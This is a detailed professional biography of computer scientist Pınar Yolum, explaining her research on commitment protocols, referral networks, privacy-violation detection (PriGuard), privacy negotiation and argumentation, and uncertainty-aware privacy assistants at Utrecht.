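# Pınar Yolum: A Professional Biography, from Commitment Protocols to Trustworthy AI at Utrecht

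## Graduate work at North Carolina State: commitment protocols and referral networks

Pınar Yolum is a computer scientist who studies how programs acting for different people can deal with one another, and when people have reason to trust them. She is Professor of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, where some pages list her as Pınar Yolum Birbil. In outline, her career runs:

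- 1998–2003: a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Marmara University, Istanbul (1998), then a master's (2000) and a doctorate (2003) in computer science at North Carolina State University in Raleigh, where she studied under Munindar P. Singh.
- After the doctorate: a postdoctoral post at the Free University of Amsterdam, then about 15 years at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul.
- 2018: the move back to the Netherlands.
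- 2023: full professor at Utrecht, from 1 May.

Her field is multi-agent systems, which are sets of interacting agents. An agent is a program that acts on its own for a person or organisation, for example by shopping for a customer or selling for a merchant. Different parties often build the agents in a system and keep their code private. A protocol is the set of rules that define which interactions the agents may have.

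Yolum worked on commitment protocols, her best-known early subject, and referral networks at the same time, and wrote her doctoral thesis on referral networks. Her own list, *Pınar Yolum's Publications*, includes a master's thesis called "Analysis of E-Commerce Protocols" in 2000 and, from the same year, a run of papers and reports with Singh on commitments. Utrecht University's catalogue of professors, in its entry *Prof. dr. P. Yolum Birbil*, gives the title of the doctoral thesis as "Properties of referral networks: emergence of authority and trust".

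### The trouble with fixed sequences

Engineers had usually written agent protocols the way they write network protocols, as finite state machines, which are diagrams of states with an arrow for each message that may come next. The running example in Yolum and Singh's *Commitment Machines* is NetBill, a protocol for selling software and documents over the internet. In their simplified version, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form. The customer then sends an electronic payment order, and the merchant replies with a receipt that lets the customer decrypt the goods.

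That sequence works, but it forbids much ordinary business. A merchant cannot advertise by sending an unrequested quote or send goods on trial, and a customer who trusts the merchant cannot accept before hearing a price. The diagram has no arrows for these actions, although they would harm no one. A designer could add arrows by hand, but the diagram contains only message names, so it doesn't show which additions are safe.

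The solution builds on Singh's proposal to define messages between agents by their public, social effect. Earlier languages defined a message by what its sender believed or intended, which, as Chopra and Singh point out in *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines*, nobody can verify from outside. IFAAMAS (2016), the foundation that oversees the field's main conference, AAMAS, later gave its influential paper award to Singh's article on this proposal, "Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles".

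### Commitments

The public effect that matters most is a commitment. C(x, y, p) means that agent x, the debtor, owes it to agent y, the creditor, to bring about p. A conditional commitment, CC(x, y, p, q), means that if p comes about, x becomes committed to y to bring about q. Agents can do six things with a commitment:

- Create: the debtor takes it on.
- Discharge: the debtor fulfils it.
- Cancel: the debtor withdraws from it, usually taking on another commitment as compensation.
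- Release: the creditor lets the debtor off.
- Assign: the creditor passes the claim to another agent, who becomes the new creditor.
- Delegate: the debtor passes the duty to another agent, who becomes the new debtor. A customer might hand a payment over to a bank in this way.

Three rules then say how commitments change as events unfold:

1. C(x, y, p) ends when p becomes true.
2. CC(x, y, p, q) ends when p becomes true, and C(x, y, q) takes its place.
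3. CC(x, y, p, q) ends when q becomes true before p does, and nothing takes its place.

A commitment machine is a protocol written in these terms, defined as a triple ⟨M, Δ, F⟩. M is a finite set of meanings, each a formula that specifies which facts and commitments hold, and no two are logically equivalent. Δ is a finite set of actions, each paired with its effect. F is the subset of M in which the protocol may acceptably stop, and any meaning in M that entails a final one must also be final. An action with effect e leads from meaning q to meaning r exactly when r follows logically from q and e together, so the agents can work out the legal moves themselves without the designer specifying each transition.

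### A purchase, step by step

For NetBill, Yolum and Singh need eight meanings, six actions and three final meanings. The actions are the six messages. Three conditional commitments carry most of the content (MR is the merchant, CT the customer):

- *accept* is CC(CT, MR, goods, pay): the customer will pay if the goods arrive.
- *promiseGoods* is CC(MR, CT, accept, goods): the merchant will send the goods if the customer makes that promise.
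- *promiseReceipt* is CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt): the merchant will send a receipt if the customer pays.

A quote creates the last two together, and the pair makes up an *offer*. Suppose the merchant opens with a quote that nobody requested:

| Step | Commitments in force afterwards | Rules at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Merchant sends quote | CC(MR, CT, accept, goods); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) | – |
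| 2. Customer accepts | C(MR, CT, goods); CC(CT, MR, goods, pay); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) | 2 |
| 3. Merchant sends goods | C(CT, MR, pay); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) | 1 and 2 |
| 4. Customer pays | C(MR, CT, receipt) | 1 and 2 |
| 5. Merchant sends receipt | none | 1 |

The protocol may stop after step 5. It may also stop after step 1, or after only a request, because at those points no one yet has an unconditional commitment.

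If the merchant sends the receipt right after the goods, before any payment, Rule 3 ends the conditional commitment about the receipt because there is nothing left to promise. The merchant has taken a risk, since the customer can now decrypt the goods, but the customer's debt, C(CT, MR, pay), remains, and the protocol cannot properly end until the customer pays. Payment then leads to the same final meaning as before. The original diagram did not include this path, but here the rules allow it without anyone having to specify it separately.

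### Compiling and planning

Reasoning over formulas at every step can take a lot of computation, so Yolum and Singh also give a procedure that compiles a commitment machine into an ordinary finite state machine. Each meaning becomes a state, and the start state is *true*, where nothing has happened yet. The procedure draws no arrow to a meaning that the current state already entails. If an action would make several meanings true at once, the arrow goes to the strongest one, which entails all the others.

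They prove that the compiled machine is deterministic, so an action has at most one outcome in any state, and sound, so it never produces a run that the commitment machine forbids. The procedure adds no transition when several meanings become true and none entails the rest, so the completeness theorem covers only commitment machines whose set of meanings includes, for any group of meanings, one that entails them all. The same must hold for the final meanings. For every run of such a machine that begins from *true*, the compiled machine has a run that ends in a meaning at least as strong, without the redundant steps.

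The NetBill table fails this condition as printed. When a quote follows a request, both *request* and *offer* are true, but neither entails the other, and no meaning in the table combines them. Applied strictly, the procedure would leave out this opening, the most ordinary one. Yolum and Singh note that adding the missing combinations to the set makes a machine complete.

Yolum and Singh (2002) presented a second version of the theory at the first AAMAS conference. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* restated commitments in the event calculus, a logic in which events start and end properties, and a property persists until an event ends it. Each commitment is such a property, and a protocol lists which properties each action starts and ends.

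This approach lets an existing planning program search for paths. Yolum and Singh gave it an empty starting point and a goal in which the merchant has delivered the software and the customer owes payment. It returned two runs. In one, the merchant quotes, the customer accepts and the merchant sends the goods. In the other, the customer accepts without waiting for a quote. An agent can replan this way whenever something unexpected happens. The 2002 version also handles goods sent on trial, which the eight NetBill meanings did not cover.

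It also adds a test that counts a run as complete if no unconditional commitment is still pending at the end. A run can be complete with an offer that nobody took up, but not with an unpaid debt, and the commitment identifies the debtor. Anyone who has seen the messages can apply the test without inspecting the agents' code. The test assumes that someone knows when the run is over, since these commitments have no deadlines and a late payer looks the same as a defaulter.

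### Objections and repairs

Most of the criticism came from people who accepted the basic idea, including Singh. He and Amit Chopra, also at North Carolina State, observed that commitment machines did not allow for incomplete information. Their example is a customer who must pay for goods and may not return them unless they turn out to be damaged. Classical logic handles such defaults badly because conclusions already drawn still hold when new facts are added. Chopra and Singh rebuilt the machines in a logic that lets exceptions override general rules. Their reasoning program then found a three-step run in which the customer accepts, receives damaged goods, and returns them, which cancels the debt. They thank Yolum for discussions, and their paper reads as an extension of the original work.

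A deeper objection is that some orderings matter for their own sake. Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo, in *Constraints among Commitments*, separate constitutive rules, which define what an action means, from regulative rules, which restrict when it may happen. Law or custom may require payment before delivery, and a pure commitment protocol cannot express that requirement. Designers who need an order tend to hide it in the preconditions of individual actions, which then fit only one protocol. In the 2002 version of NetBill, for example, payment takes effect only once the goods have arrived, and a receipt only once the customer has paid. The second condition rules out the receipt-first path that the commitment machine had allowed.

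Baldoni and colleagues propose a separate language, 2CL, for the regulative part. Its constraints relate facts and commitments, such as "b may not hold until a has held", without specifying which actions bring them about. They needed seven action definitions and three constraints to describe the Contract Net Protocol, in which an initiator invites bids for a task. By changing one constraint and no actions, they produced a variant in which bidders need not answer. 2CL is compatible with Yolum and Singh's principle that a protocol should constrain its participants no more than the interaction requires, and it gives the designer a way to state those requirements.

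The third problem is the hardest for real systems. Singh and Chopra's *Clouseau* (2020) credits Yolum and Singh with the idea of computing directly with commitments, but adds that this line of work assumes a single machine that sees everything. Real agents see only the messages they send and receive, and messages take time to arrive.

King, Günay and colleagues, in *Tosca* (2017), show how agents can come to disagree about a commitment. For example, a merchant commits to ship goods once the customer has paid a third party that holds the money in escrow. The customer pays and concludes that the merchant now owes the goods, but the merchant doesn't conclude this because it hasn't seen the payment. Tosca uses the commitments to work out which messages agents must forward and to whom. In this case, the customer tells the merchant about the payment. King and colleagues prove that such forwarding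 can always bring the agents back into agreement, though an autonomous agent may decline to forward anything.

*Clouseau* goes further and generates the whole message protocol from the commitments and a list of what each agent can do. Its example is NetBill with deadlines added. Singh and Chopra prove that the generated protocol allows exactly the runs that the specification allows. They also prove that, if the specification is consistent, agents never hold conflicting information and can always proceed to an end. They left a practical trial for later. At Boğaziçi, Yolum went on to build her own tools for checking and generating protocols.

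### Referral networks

A commitment protocol governs a deal between agents that have already found each other. Yolum's doctoral work addresses the earlier problem of how an agent finds a provider worth dealing with when there is no central directory and nobody vouches for quality. Yolum and Singh presented the core of this work in *Emergent Properties of Referral Systems* (2003) and in a longer journal version, *Engineering Self-Organizing Referral Networks for Trustworthy Service Selection* (2005).

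They treat trust as a relation between two parties for a particular purpose. A customer may trust a travel agency with a holiday but not with a medical question, and two customers of the same provider may reasonably disagree about whether to trust it. No outside body can therefore decide who is trustworthy, so each agent has to learn whom to trust.

The agents learn through referrals. Each agent knows a number of others, its acquaintances, and keeps a few of them as neighbours. To find a service, it queries the neighbours most likely to help. A neighbour answers if it has the right expertise. Otherwise, it may refer the asker to some of its own neighbours, which the asker then queries. For example, agent 1 asks agents 2 and 3. Agent 2 answers, and agent 3 refers agent 1 to agent 5, which agent 1 then queries.

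The asker then rates the answer. It scores each acquaintance on expertise (how good its services are) and sociability (how good its referrals are). A good answer raises the expertise score of the agent that gave it and the sociability scores of the agents whose referrals led there, while a bad answer lowers them. From time to time, each agent uses these scores to choose new neighbours and drop old ones, so the network changes without central control.

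To match queries with expertise, Yolum and Singh describe both as lists of numbers, one for each of n subject areas. The capability of an agent with expertise e for a query q is

Σ(qᵢ · eᵢ) / √(n · Σqᵢ²)

This resembles the cosine measure used in document search, except that it does not divide by the magnitude of e, so greater expertise scores higher.

Yolum and Singh studied the system by simulation. Their 2005 paper used 400 agents, of which 5% to 25% were providers and the rest consumers. Each provider was expert in one of four subject areas. Each agent started with four to eight randomly chosen neighbours and could change them after every two queries. Chains of referrals stopped after three steps, and each reported result is an average of three runs. The program, rather than human users, generated queries from the consumers' interests and answers from the providers' expertise, then graded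 the answers with the capability formula. The agents had no incentive to mislead one another, and Yolum and Singh left incentives for taking part to further research.

The clearest finding is that a way of choosing neighbours that looks sensible for each agent can ruin the network for all. If every consumer keeps only the best providers it knows, and there are more providers than neighbour slots, the network moves towards a bipartite graph, in which every link runs from a consumer to a provider. Providers in this model give no referrals, so consumers can't discover new agents and the network stops changing. If consumers instead keep only the agents that give the best referrals, they link to each other and lose their links to providers, and the network breaks into separate pieces. Weighing both service and referrals prevents the bipartite outcome, because some consumers keep other consumers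 that give good referrals as neighbours.

Yolum and Singh compared three referral policies: referring every neighbour, referring only the best match, and referring all neighbours above a capability threshold. They measured how close consumers ended up to suitable providers and how many good answers they got per agent contacted. Referring everyone did worst on closeness. Thresholds above 0.2 brought consumers closest to suitable providers, but there was a trade-off. The strictest thresholds, 0.4 and 0.5, yielded the fewest good answers per agent contacted, because agents gave so few referrals that consumers seldom reached the providers near them. The differences are modest. In the plots of their 2003 paper, closeness varies only between about 0.075 and 0.105, and even the best setting yields fewer than one good answer for every ten agents contacted.

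The thesis title also promises the emergence of authority. To measure it, Yolum and Singh borrowed PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages, and counted a neighbour link as a vote:

P(i) = d · Σ P(j)/|Nⱼ| + (1 − d)

The sum runs over all agents j that have i as a neighbour, |Nⱼ| is the number of neighbours j has, and d is 0.85. An agent ranks high if high-ranking agents keep it as a neighbour and have few other neighbours.

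Authorities emerged most strongly where providers were scarce. When 5% of agents were providers and every agent referred all its neighbours, the top agent scored 54 and the fiftieth 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores were much closer, at 3.68 and 1.58. Five agents scored above 20 when consumers chose neighbours only for expertise, but no strong authority appeared when they chose only for sociability.

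Together with the earlier results, these numbers make it hard to use authority as a measure of a network's health. Referring everyone produced the most dominant agents but also left consumers furthest from the full range of providers. Choosing neighbours for expertise alone produced strong authorities but eventually froze the network. Yolum and Singh regard strong authorities as useful in commerce, where they indicate that consumers have found good providers. They warn that in a network where colleagues answer each other's questions, the same pattern may mean that a few experts are doing most of the work.

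## Boğaziçi University: checking protocols, choosing services and detecting privacy violations

Yolum's first post after her doctorate was at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which a 2003 paper gives as her affiliation. The publications she lists from the next few years include one with Jan Treur, Catholijn Jonker and eleven others on automated support for managing emergencies. She also wrote several with Treur and Mark Hoogendoorn on analysing how well an organisation performs.

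She then joined the computer engineering department at Boğaziçi University, probably in 2003 or 2004. In her inaugural lecture at Utrecht, *Daring to Trust AI*, Yolum (2024) says she spent roughly 15 years at Boğaziçi, and Utrecht University lists a 2005 Boğaziçi prize for academic work among her awards. She rose from assistant to associate to full professor. She was probably a full professor by 2016, because her master's student Nefise Yağlıkçı, in *Argumentation for Protecting Users' Privacy in Online Social Networks* (2016), thanked her as "Prof." and a member of the thesis committee as "Assist. Prof." The department named her its best instructor in 2015, and Turkey's research council, TÜBİTAK, paid for a sabbatical at Cornell University. Boğaziçi University's undated staff list, *Faculty Members*, includes her among the adjunct faculty, so she seems to have kept a connection to the department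 after she left.

TÜBİTAK also funded much of the research. Her Utrecht University staff page, *Prof. dr. Pinar Yolum Birbil*, lists her as a researcher on a sign-language tutor (2007–2009), a system in which agents cooperate on optimisation problems (2008–2011) and a search engine for radiology cases (2011–2014). Other projects dealt with online services and with privacy in social networks.

Students did much of this work. Yolum credits Akın Günay, Özgür Kafalı and Nadin Kökciyan with leading the research on detecting privacy violations, and Dilara Keküllüoğlu with leading the work on negotiation. She says many of her students became academics. Kökciyan had moved to King's College London by 2017.

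### Checking and generating protocols

Yolum's papers "Towards Design Tools for Protocol Development" (2005) and "Design Time Analysis of Multiagent Protocols" (2007) are about catching errors in commitment protocols before anyone builds agents to use them. These protocols let agents work out their own legal moves, which makes a designer's mistakes harder to spot than in a diagram that shows every move. Suppose that in a version of NetBill, a protocol for selling software, payment takes effect only after the goods arrive, and the merchant can send the goods only after payment. Each rule looks sensible, but together they leave both parties waiting forever. A designer who finds the error before any agent is built has to change only one rule, but once several firms have written private agents around the protocol, all those agents have to change.

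An agent may also promise more than it can deliver. Günay and Yolum worked on detecting conflicts between commitments (2011) and on checking whether an agent can meet all its commitments (2013).

In open systems, two agents may also meet with no protocol in place. Günay, Yolum and Michael Winikoff developed a method (2013, 2015) that lets an agent generate candidate protocols itself and rank them. A merchant that wants to be paid could propose CC(merchant, customer, pay, goods), under which it delivers once the customer has paid, or CC(customer, merchant, goods, pay), under which it delivers first. Both can end in payment, but under the second the customer may take the goods and not pay, so a cautious merchant would rank it lower. The method has the agent generate the commitments, whereas Singh and Chopra's later *Clouseau* needs somebody to write them first.

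### Choosing services by experience

The referral networks from Yolum's doctorate helped consumers find service providers. She and Murat Şensoy then studied what consumers should tell each other about the providers they had used. Consumers usually share ratings, but these leave out the rater's reasons. For example, one customer might give a shop two stars because delivery took a week. Another customer, who wants the lowest price and can wait a month, learns nothing useful from that rating and may avoid the shop that would suit them best.

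Şensoy and Yolum proposed instead that consumers share descriptions of what they asked for and what they got, so that each reader could apply her own standards. Programs need an ontology to do this, which is a formal vocabulary that defines a subject's concepts and how they relate. No vocabulary covers everything that consumers care about, so Şensoy and Yolum also studied how consumers could extend one together. "Poyraz", a 2009 paper with Jie Zhang and Robin Cohen, addressed deception, which the referral simulations had left out.

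### PriGuard: detecting privacy violations

A detailed account of a purchase also reveals more about the customer than a star rating does. People reveal far more on social networks, where others also share information about them. Privacy on these networks became Yolum's main subject from about 2012. The fullest system for detecting privacy violations is PriGuard (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2016), which is built from the two tools already described, commitments and ontologies.

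Dennis, a character in their examples, is happy for his friends to see his pictures but doesn't want them to know where he is. Suppose he is about to post a photo of himself in front of the Eiffel Tower and leaves the location blank. PriGuard handles the case like this:

1. Dennis states his wishes. For each type of post he picks people who may see it and people who may not. If he puts someone in both groups, his agent assumes that the person may not, unless he chooses the opposite default.
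2. His agent turns the wishes into conditional commitments, with the social network as debtor. One is CC(network, Dennis, *X is a friend and P is a picture post about Dennis*, *X can see P*). The other is CC(network, Dennis, *X is a friend and P is a post about Dennis that reveals a location*, *X cannot see P*).
3. The agent describes the situation in the terms of an ontology. Dennis shares post P, P contains a picture, and his friends Charlie and Eve are in the audience.
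4. A reasoning program applies general rules to these facts. People in the audience of a post can see it. A post is about the person who created it and anyone it tags. A post whose picture carries a location is a location post, even if the user never named the place.
5. For each commitment, PriGuard searches for a person and a post that meet the condition while the promised result fails. Charlie and Eve are friends, and they would see a post that reveals Dennis's location, so PriGuard reports both names along with the facts behind the result. Dennis can drop them from the audience or keep the photo to himself.

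In Kökciyan and Yolum's own run of this example, Dennis's location is revealed by a geotag, which is location data stored in the photo file. PriGuard can reason the same way from a landmark, but it has no image recognition, so a person or another program must first supply the facts that the picture shows the Eiffel Tower and where the tower stands. The landmark case matters because Facebook was already removing geotags from photos, which does not hide a tower in the background.

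Kökciyan and Yolum also had to change the theory to handle privacy. In the original commitment machines, a conditional commitment ends if the promised result is delivered before the condition is met. But the network commits a breach if it shows Dennis's pictures to Charlie before Dennis has accepted Charlie as a friend. Kökciyan and Yolum therefore count a commitment as fulfilled only when both its condition and the promised result hold. The search in step 5 doesn't fully apply this rule, because it checks only cases where the condition is met. To detect a stranger looking at his pictures, Dennis would need another commitment that bars strangers from seeing them.

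Searching the whole network for every check would be slow, so PriGuard starts with the user's own posts, then adds those of the user's connections, then those of their connections, and stops when it finds a violation. Kökciyan and Yolum prove that every violation it reports is real and that it finds a violation if one exists, provided that it is allowed to search the entire network and that its facts and rules are correct.

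That proviso matters a great deal. Under one of the rules, if Dennis posts a photo that tags Charlie and Charlie posts his own location, Charlie's post reveals Dennis's location too. The rule as written has no condition about time, so a photo from last summer and a check-in from this morning would trigger it, and the alarm would still count as correct under the proof.

### How well PriGuard works

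Kökciyan and Yolum sort violations by who reveals the information and whether others see it directly or have to infer it. They asked 330 Facebook users in Turkey about scenarios of each kind:

| Who reveals it, and how | Example | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user, directly | Alice shares a picture with friends, though she wants nobody to see her pictures | 47% had shared something with the wrong settings |
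| Someone else, directly | Charlie tags Alice in a public concert photo | 77% had been in a similar situation |
| The user, by inference | Dennis posts a geotagged photo | 99% could infer new information from another user's post |
| Someone else, by inference | Charlie's location post gives away Dennis, who has just posted a photo of them both | 96% could infer a user's location from a friend's |

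The last two figures measure what people can infer, so they don't show how often those inferences harm anyone. The respondents were also recruited through Facebook, and 78% were women.

PriGuard handles all four examples. Kökciyan and Yolum judged that Facebook's own settings handled only the first kind and that two published access-control systems handled two each. Only PriGuard caught the fourth kind, because the others check each post separately and neither post is a violation on its own. They compared the designs on paper because the rival systems' code wasn't available to run.

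To test speed, they took five real networks from Facebook and Google+ and planted the concert-photo violation in each. Checking a user and her direct connections took at most 19 milliseconds. Checking an entire network took 30 milliseconds with 535 users and about 26 seconds with 65,328. The smaller check matters most because it was enough for all the kinds of leak in the survey.

These tests used real friendships but a made-up offending post, and they timed detection for only one kind of violation. Nobody measured how many false alarms a person would get in a normal week. PriGuard also needs to read other people's posts and assumes the network has promised to respect each user's wishes, so a real operator would have to allow that access and make that promise.

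### Settling disputes by argument

In the concert example, Charlie wants everyone to see the photo and Alice wants nobody to. PriGuard can report the conflict, but no setting satisfies both, so Alice can only ask Charlie to change the audience or take the picture down. Yolum's group next had the agents settle such disputes before anything was posted.

Kokciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum (2016), in *An Argumentation Approach for Resolving Privacy Disputes in Online Social Networks*, did this by letting agents argue. In their system, PriArg, each argument rests on assumptions, and an opponent attacks it by proving the contrary of one of them. Their example is a photo that Alice wants to share, in which Bob wears a wristband from Oktoberfest:

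- Bob's agent objects that the wristband places him at a festival. This assumes that the wristband is not an ordinary object.
- Alice's agent replies that a shop called Gifty sells the same wristband, which makes it ordinary. This assumes that Gifty is in business.
- Bob's agent asks a friend's agent for help and learns that Gifty's website is down, which suggests that the shop has closed. This assumes that Gifty has only one website.
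- Alice's agent points to a second website.

Bob's agent has no answer, so the exchange ends. Another program then checks whether the case for sharing can be defended against every attack. It can, so Alice posts the photo.

Kokciyan and colleagues put the first four stages of the story to 36 people in interviews, nearly all of them graduate students, and to 68 people in an online survey. The percentages are those who would share the photo:

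| Stage of the dispute | Interviews | Online survey | PriArg's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't consult Bob | 83% | 65% | Share |
| Bob objects | 6% | 7% | Don't share |
| Alice mentions the shop | 53% | 21% | Share |
| Bob says the shop has closed | 3% | 7% | Don't share |

PriArg's decision differs from the online majority's at the third stage, where almost four in five would have kept the photo private. In the interviews, barely half sided with Alice, even though the interviewers had repeatedly told people to judge by the information given and set their own preferences aside. Some participants thought the shop was a weak argument. Others felt that once Bob had said no, Alice shouldn't push him without a very strong reason.

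Kokciyan and colleagues suggest either using a more sceptical standard for accepting arguments or ranking arguments by strength. A more sceptical standard would probably not help here, because nothing attacks the argument about the shop at that stage, so the usual sceptical standards accept it as well. Ranking could change the outcome if Bob's objection outranked Alice's reply. Neither repair fully satisfies the view that Bob's refusal should stand even if he can't defend it.

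Arguing itself reveals private information, because Bob's agent must give reasons. The agent can make them less specific, for instance by objecting to "leisure" pictures when Bob's real worry is festivals, but Alice still learns something about what he wants to hide.

### Negotiating with points

Often a smaller audience would suit both parties, so they don't need to settle who is right. An earlier system by Yavuz Mester, Kökciyan and Yolum (2015) let agents bargain over the audience, but the sharer's agent always gave in. *Preserving Privacy as Social Responsibility in Online Social Networks* (Kekulluoglu, Kokciyan and Yolum, 2017) gave both sides a way to weigh an offer, then added a memory of past favours. The paper dates from Yolum's move and lists both Boğaziçi and Utrecht as her affiliations.

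To find realistic privacy rules, they interviewed ten acquaintances about photos. One, a teacher, didn't want students or their parents to see beach pictures. Others didn't want friends in a city they were visiting to find out they were in town.

In the worked example, Bob wants to show ten people a picture of Alice eating out. Alice objects to two colleagues, David and Irene, under a rule to which she gives a weight of 6 out of 10, and to Errol under a rule with a weight of 3. Bob's utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how well an offer suits him, is the share of his original audience that remains. Alice's is

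1 − Σ(wₖ · vₖ) / (10 · v)

where wₖ is the weight of rule k, vₖ is the number of people in the current audience who break it, and v is the number who broke any rule at the start. The full audience gives her 1 − (6·2 + 3·1)/(10·3) = 0.5. Alice accepts nothing below 0.8, and Bob nothing below 0.7.

Kekulluoglu and colleagues tried two one-off strategies. Alice's agent can raise its most important objection first and stop once the offer is good enough, or raise all its objections at once and back down only if Bob's agent refuses. The reciprocal version adds points. Both users in a pair start with five points, which they can use only with each other, and the person sharing a post gives points to the person who tolerates it. By default, a point is worth 0.1 of utility.

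| Method | People removed | Points Bob pays | Bob's utility | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main objection first | David, Irene | – | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All objections at once | David, Irene, Errol | – | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Reciprocal, first picture | nobody | 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Reciprocal, second picture | David | 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are based on the main-objection-first strategy, and their utilities include the points. Bob has no points left after the second picture, so he must restrict his audiences to suit Alice until she posts something about him and returns some of the points.

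The experiments were simulations with 25 pairs of agents from a Facebook friendship network. Each agent got two or three rules modelled on the interviews, and every post broke all of the other agent's rules. Under the reciprocal strategies each pair negotiated ten posts in turn. Kekulluoglu and colleagues scored each outcome with a measure they call preserved privacy:

u₁ · u₂ · (1 − |u₁ − u₂|)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities. The last factor lowers the score of deals with unequal utilities. For example, utilities of 0.7 and 0.8 give a score of 0.50, while 1 and 0.56, which have the same product, give 0.31.

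On average, both one-off strategies beat the usual practice of letting the uploader decide alone. But in pairs where at least one agent wanted most of the audience removed, they did noticeably worse than that practice, because talks often failed and nobody shared anything. Reciprocity did well in these pairs, since an agent could accept a poor deal now in return for a better one later. Points combined with raising all objections at once did best overall among the five basic methods. Points combined with raising the main objection first did worse, partly because one agent could run out of points and have nothing to offer. Hybrids that tried a one-off deal first and turned to points when it failed did better than both reciprocal versions.

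The name of the measure is misleading, because the score reflects how well and how evenly a deal suits both sides. If Bob doesn't post the picture, Alice's privacy is perfect, but the score is 0 because Bob's utility is 0. A reader who cares only about Alice's privacy would rank some of these outcomes differently. The reversal among the strict pairs comes largely from this choice of measure.

Each agent's utilities are private, so Alice's agent could exaggerate the harm to collect more points. The simulations didn't include agents that cheat. Bob can also ignore the outcome and post anyway. Kekulluoglu and colleagues left the question of whether people would negotiate this way to a later user study.

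## Utrecht University and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre

In her inaugural lecture, Yolum thanks the Netherlands for "a second chance" to continue as an AI academic, but she gives no reason for leaving Turkey in 2018. Utrecht University's catalogue of professors records only the chair she has held since May 2023, so her first post there is unclear. She now leads the Responsible AI group, which she called "newly formed" in July 2024. Utrecht University's *People* lists Intelligent Systems as a separate group, and it is unclear whether she started in that one.

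She had coordinated the AI master's programme for four years when she became its leader at the start of 2024. With Brianne McGonigle, Jessica Dorsey, Martijn Oosterbaan and Imar de Vries she founded the Global Justice Investigations Lab, which set up a course on using digital methods to study human rights and environmental abuses. Utrecht University lists a distinction she shared with these four and two others in March 2025.

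Soon after her move, Yolum joined the researchers of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a programme on people and AI systems that work as a team. Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* gives its duration as 2020 to 2029. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds it through the national research council, NWO. Six universities take part: VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* sets out four lines of research:

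- Collaborative: how to build agents that work with people and take account of each side's strengths and limits.
- Adaptive: how to cope when the team or its surroundings change.
- Responsible: how to make ethical and legal concerns part of the design.
- Explainable: how people and agents can explain to each other what is happening and what they want.

By October 2025 she was on the Centre's executive board, according to the biography for her keynote *Operationalizing Trust for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

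### Five phrases

Yolum gave her inaugural lecture, "Daring to Trust AI", on 2 July 2024. She calls it unrealistic to demand, as people often do, that AI be accountable, transparent, fair, explainable and ethical all at once, since we put up with opaque institutions and unethical people. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because tolerating one opaque institution doesn't justify building another. She makes a better case in the 2025 keynote, where she says that such principles don't specify how AI should behave when it deals with people.

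Her alternative is trust, which she describes as relative and as something that requires an action. It is also no guarantee, because to trust is to take a risk for the benefit it will bring. She then names five phrases that a trustworthy system should be able to say:

- "I don't know": the system recognises the limits of its competence.
- "Here is why": it gives reasons that the user can follow, which need not describe the whole computation.
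- "I got this": it works out which social norms apply and acts on them without detailed instructions.
- "Fair enough": it accepts that somebody else has a point, and gives way.
- "With all due respect": it disagrees with its user and declines to act.

These phrases partly overlap with the old list, since "Here is why" is a form of explainability. But they describe behaviour, so a researcher can build a system that does one of these things and test how well it does it. Yolum's group has done this mainly with privacy assistants, agents that help a user decide what to share.

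### An assistant that hands decisions back

In the lecture, Yolum said that most AI systems could not judge their own limits, and that a system that could not decide between two answers might pick one more or less arbitrarily. That was a broad claim about the systems of mid-2024, when chatbots could already answer "I don't know". Her group had already run a harder test on photos, which checked whether a system gives that answer in the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

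Her earlier assistant PriGuard needed users to state their privacy wishes, but people often share things they say they consider private. Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions*, built one that learns from labelled pictures instead. They call it PURE. An ordinary classifier turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so even a picture unlike any in its training gets a verdict, and often a confident one. PURE treats the outputs as amounts of evidence:

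1. A neural network takes in the picture and produces two positive numbers, the evidence that it is private (e₁) and the evidence that it is public (e₂).
2. PURE adds 1 to each, so α = e₁ + 1 and β = e₂ + 1.
3. The probability that the picture is private is α/(α + β). The uncertainty is 2/(α + β), which is 1 when there is no evidence at all and falls as evidence of either kind grows.
4. If the uncertainty is above a threshold that the user has chosen, PURE hands the decision back. Otherwise it labels the picture private or public.

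Suppose a picture yields 17 units of evidence for private and 1 for public. The probability that it is private is 18/20, or 90%, and the uncertainty is 0.1. For a second picture with 0.5 and 0.1 units, the probability is 58% and the uncertainty is 0.77. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.7, PURE labels the first picture and leaves the second for the user to decide.

Yolum gives two reasons for an assistant to say "I don't know". It may never have seen a picture of a party, or a picture may contain conflicting signs, such as a baby (private) in an outdoor scene (public). The uncertainty formula alone covers only the first. Nine units of evidence on each side give a probability of 50% but an uncertainty of only 0.1, so PURE would still pick a label. Training should make such cases rarer, because it penalises evidence for the wrong label. If people disagree about a certain kind of picture, that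 penalty should push the network to produce little evidence either way.

Aycı and colleagues used 32,000 pictures from PicAlert, a collection of Flickr photos from 2010 that 81 people had labelled. They counted a picture as private if at least one person had called it private. They trained PURE on 27,000 pictures and tested it on the other 5,000:

| Pictures handed back | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
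| none | 89% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 25% | 95% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 75% | 99% |

So the uncertainty score does pick out the risky cases. Aycı and colleagues also say that PURE would have got most of the uncertain pictures wrong, but their own figures contradict this. When PURE labels all 5,000 pictures itself, it makes about 550 mistakes. When it hands 1,250 back to the user, it makes about 190 mistakes on the remaining 3,750. It would therefore have made about 360 mistakes on the 1,250 and labelled roughly 70% of them correctly. Handing them back may be justified to avoid a leak, but it gives the user a good deal of unnecessary work.

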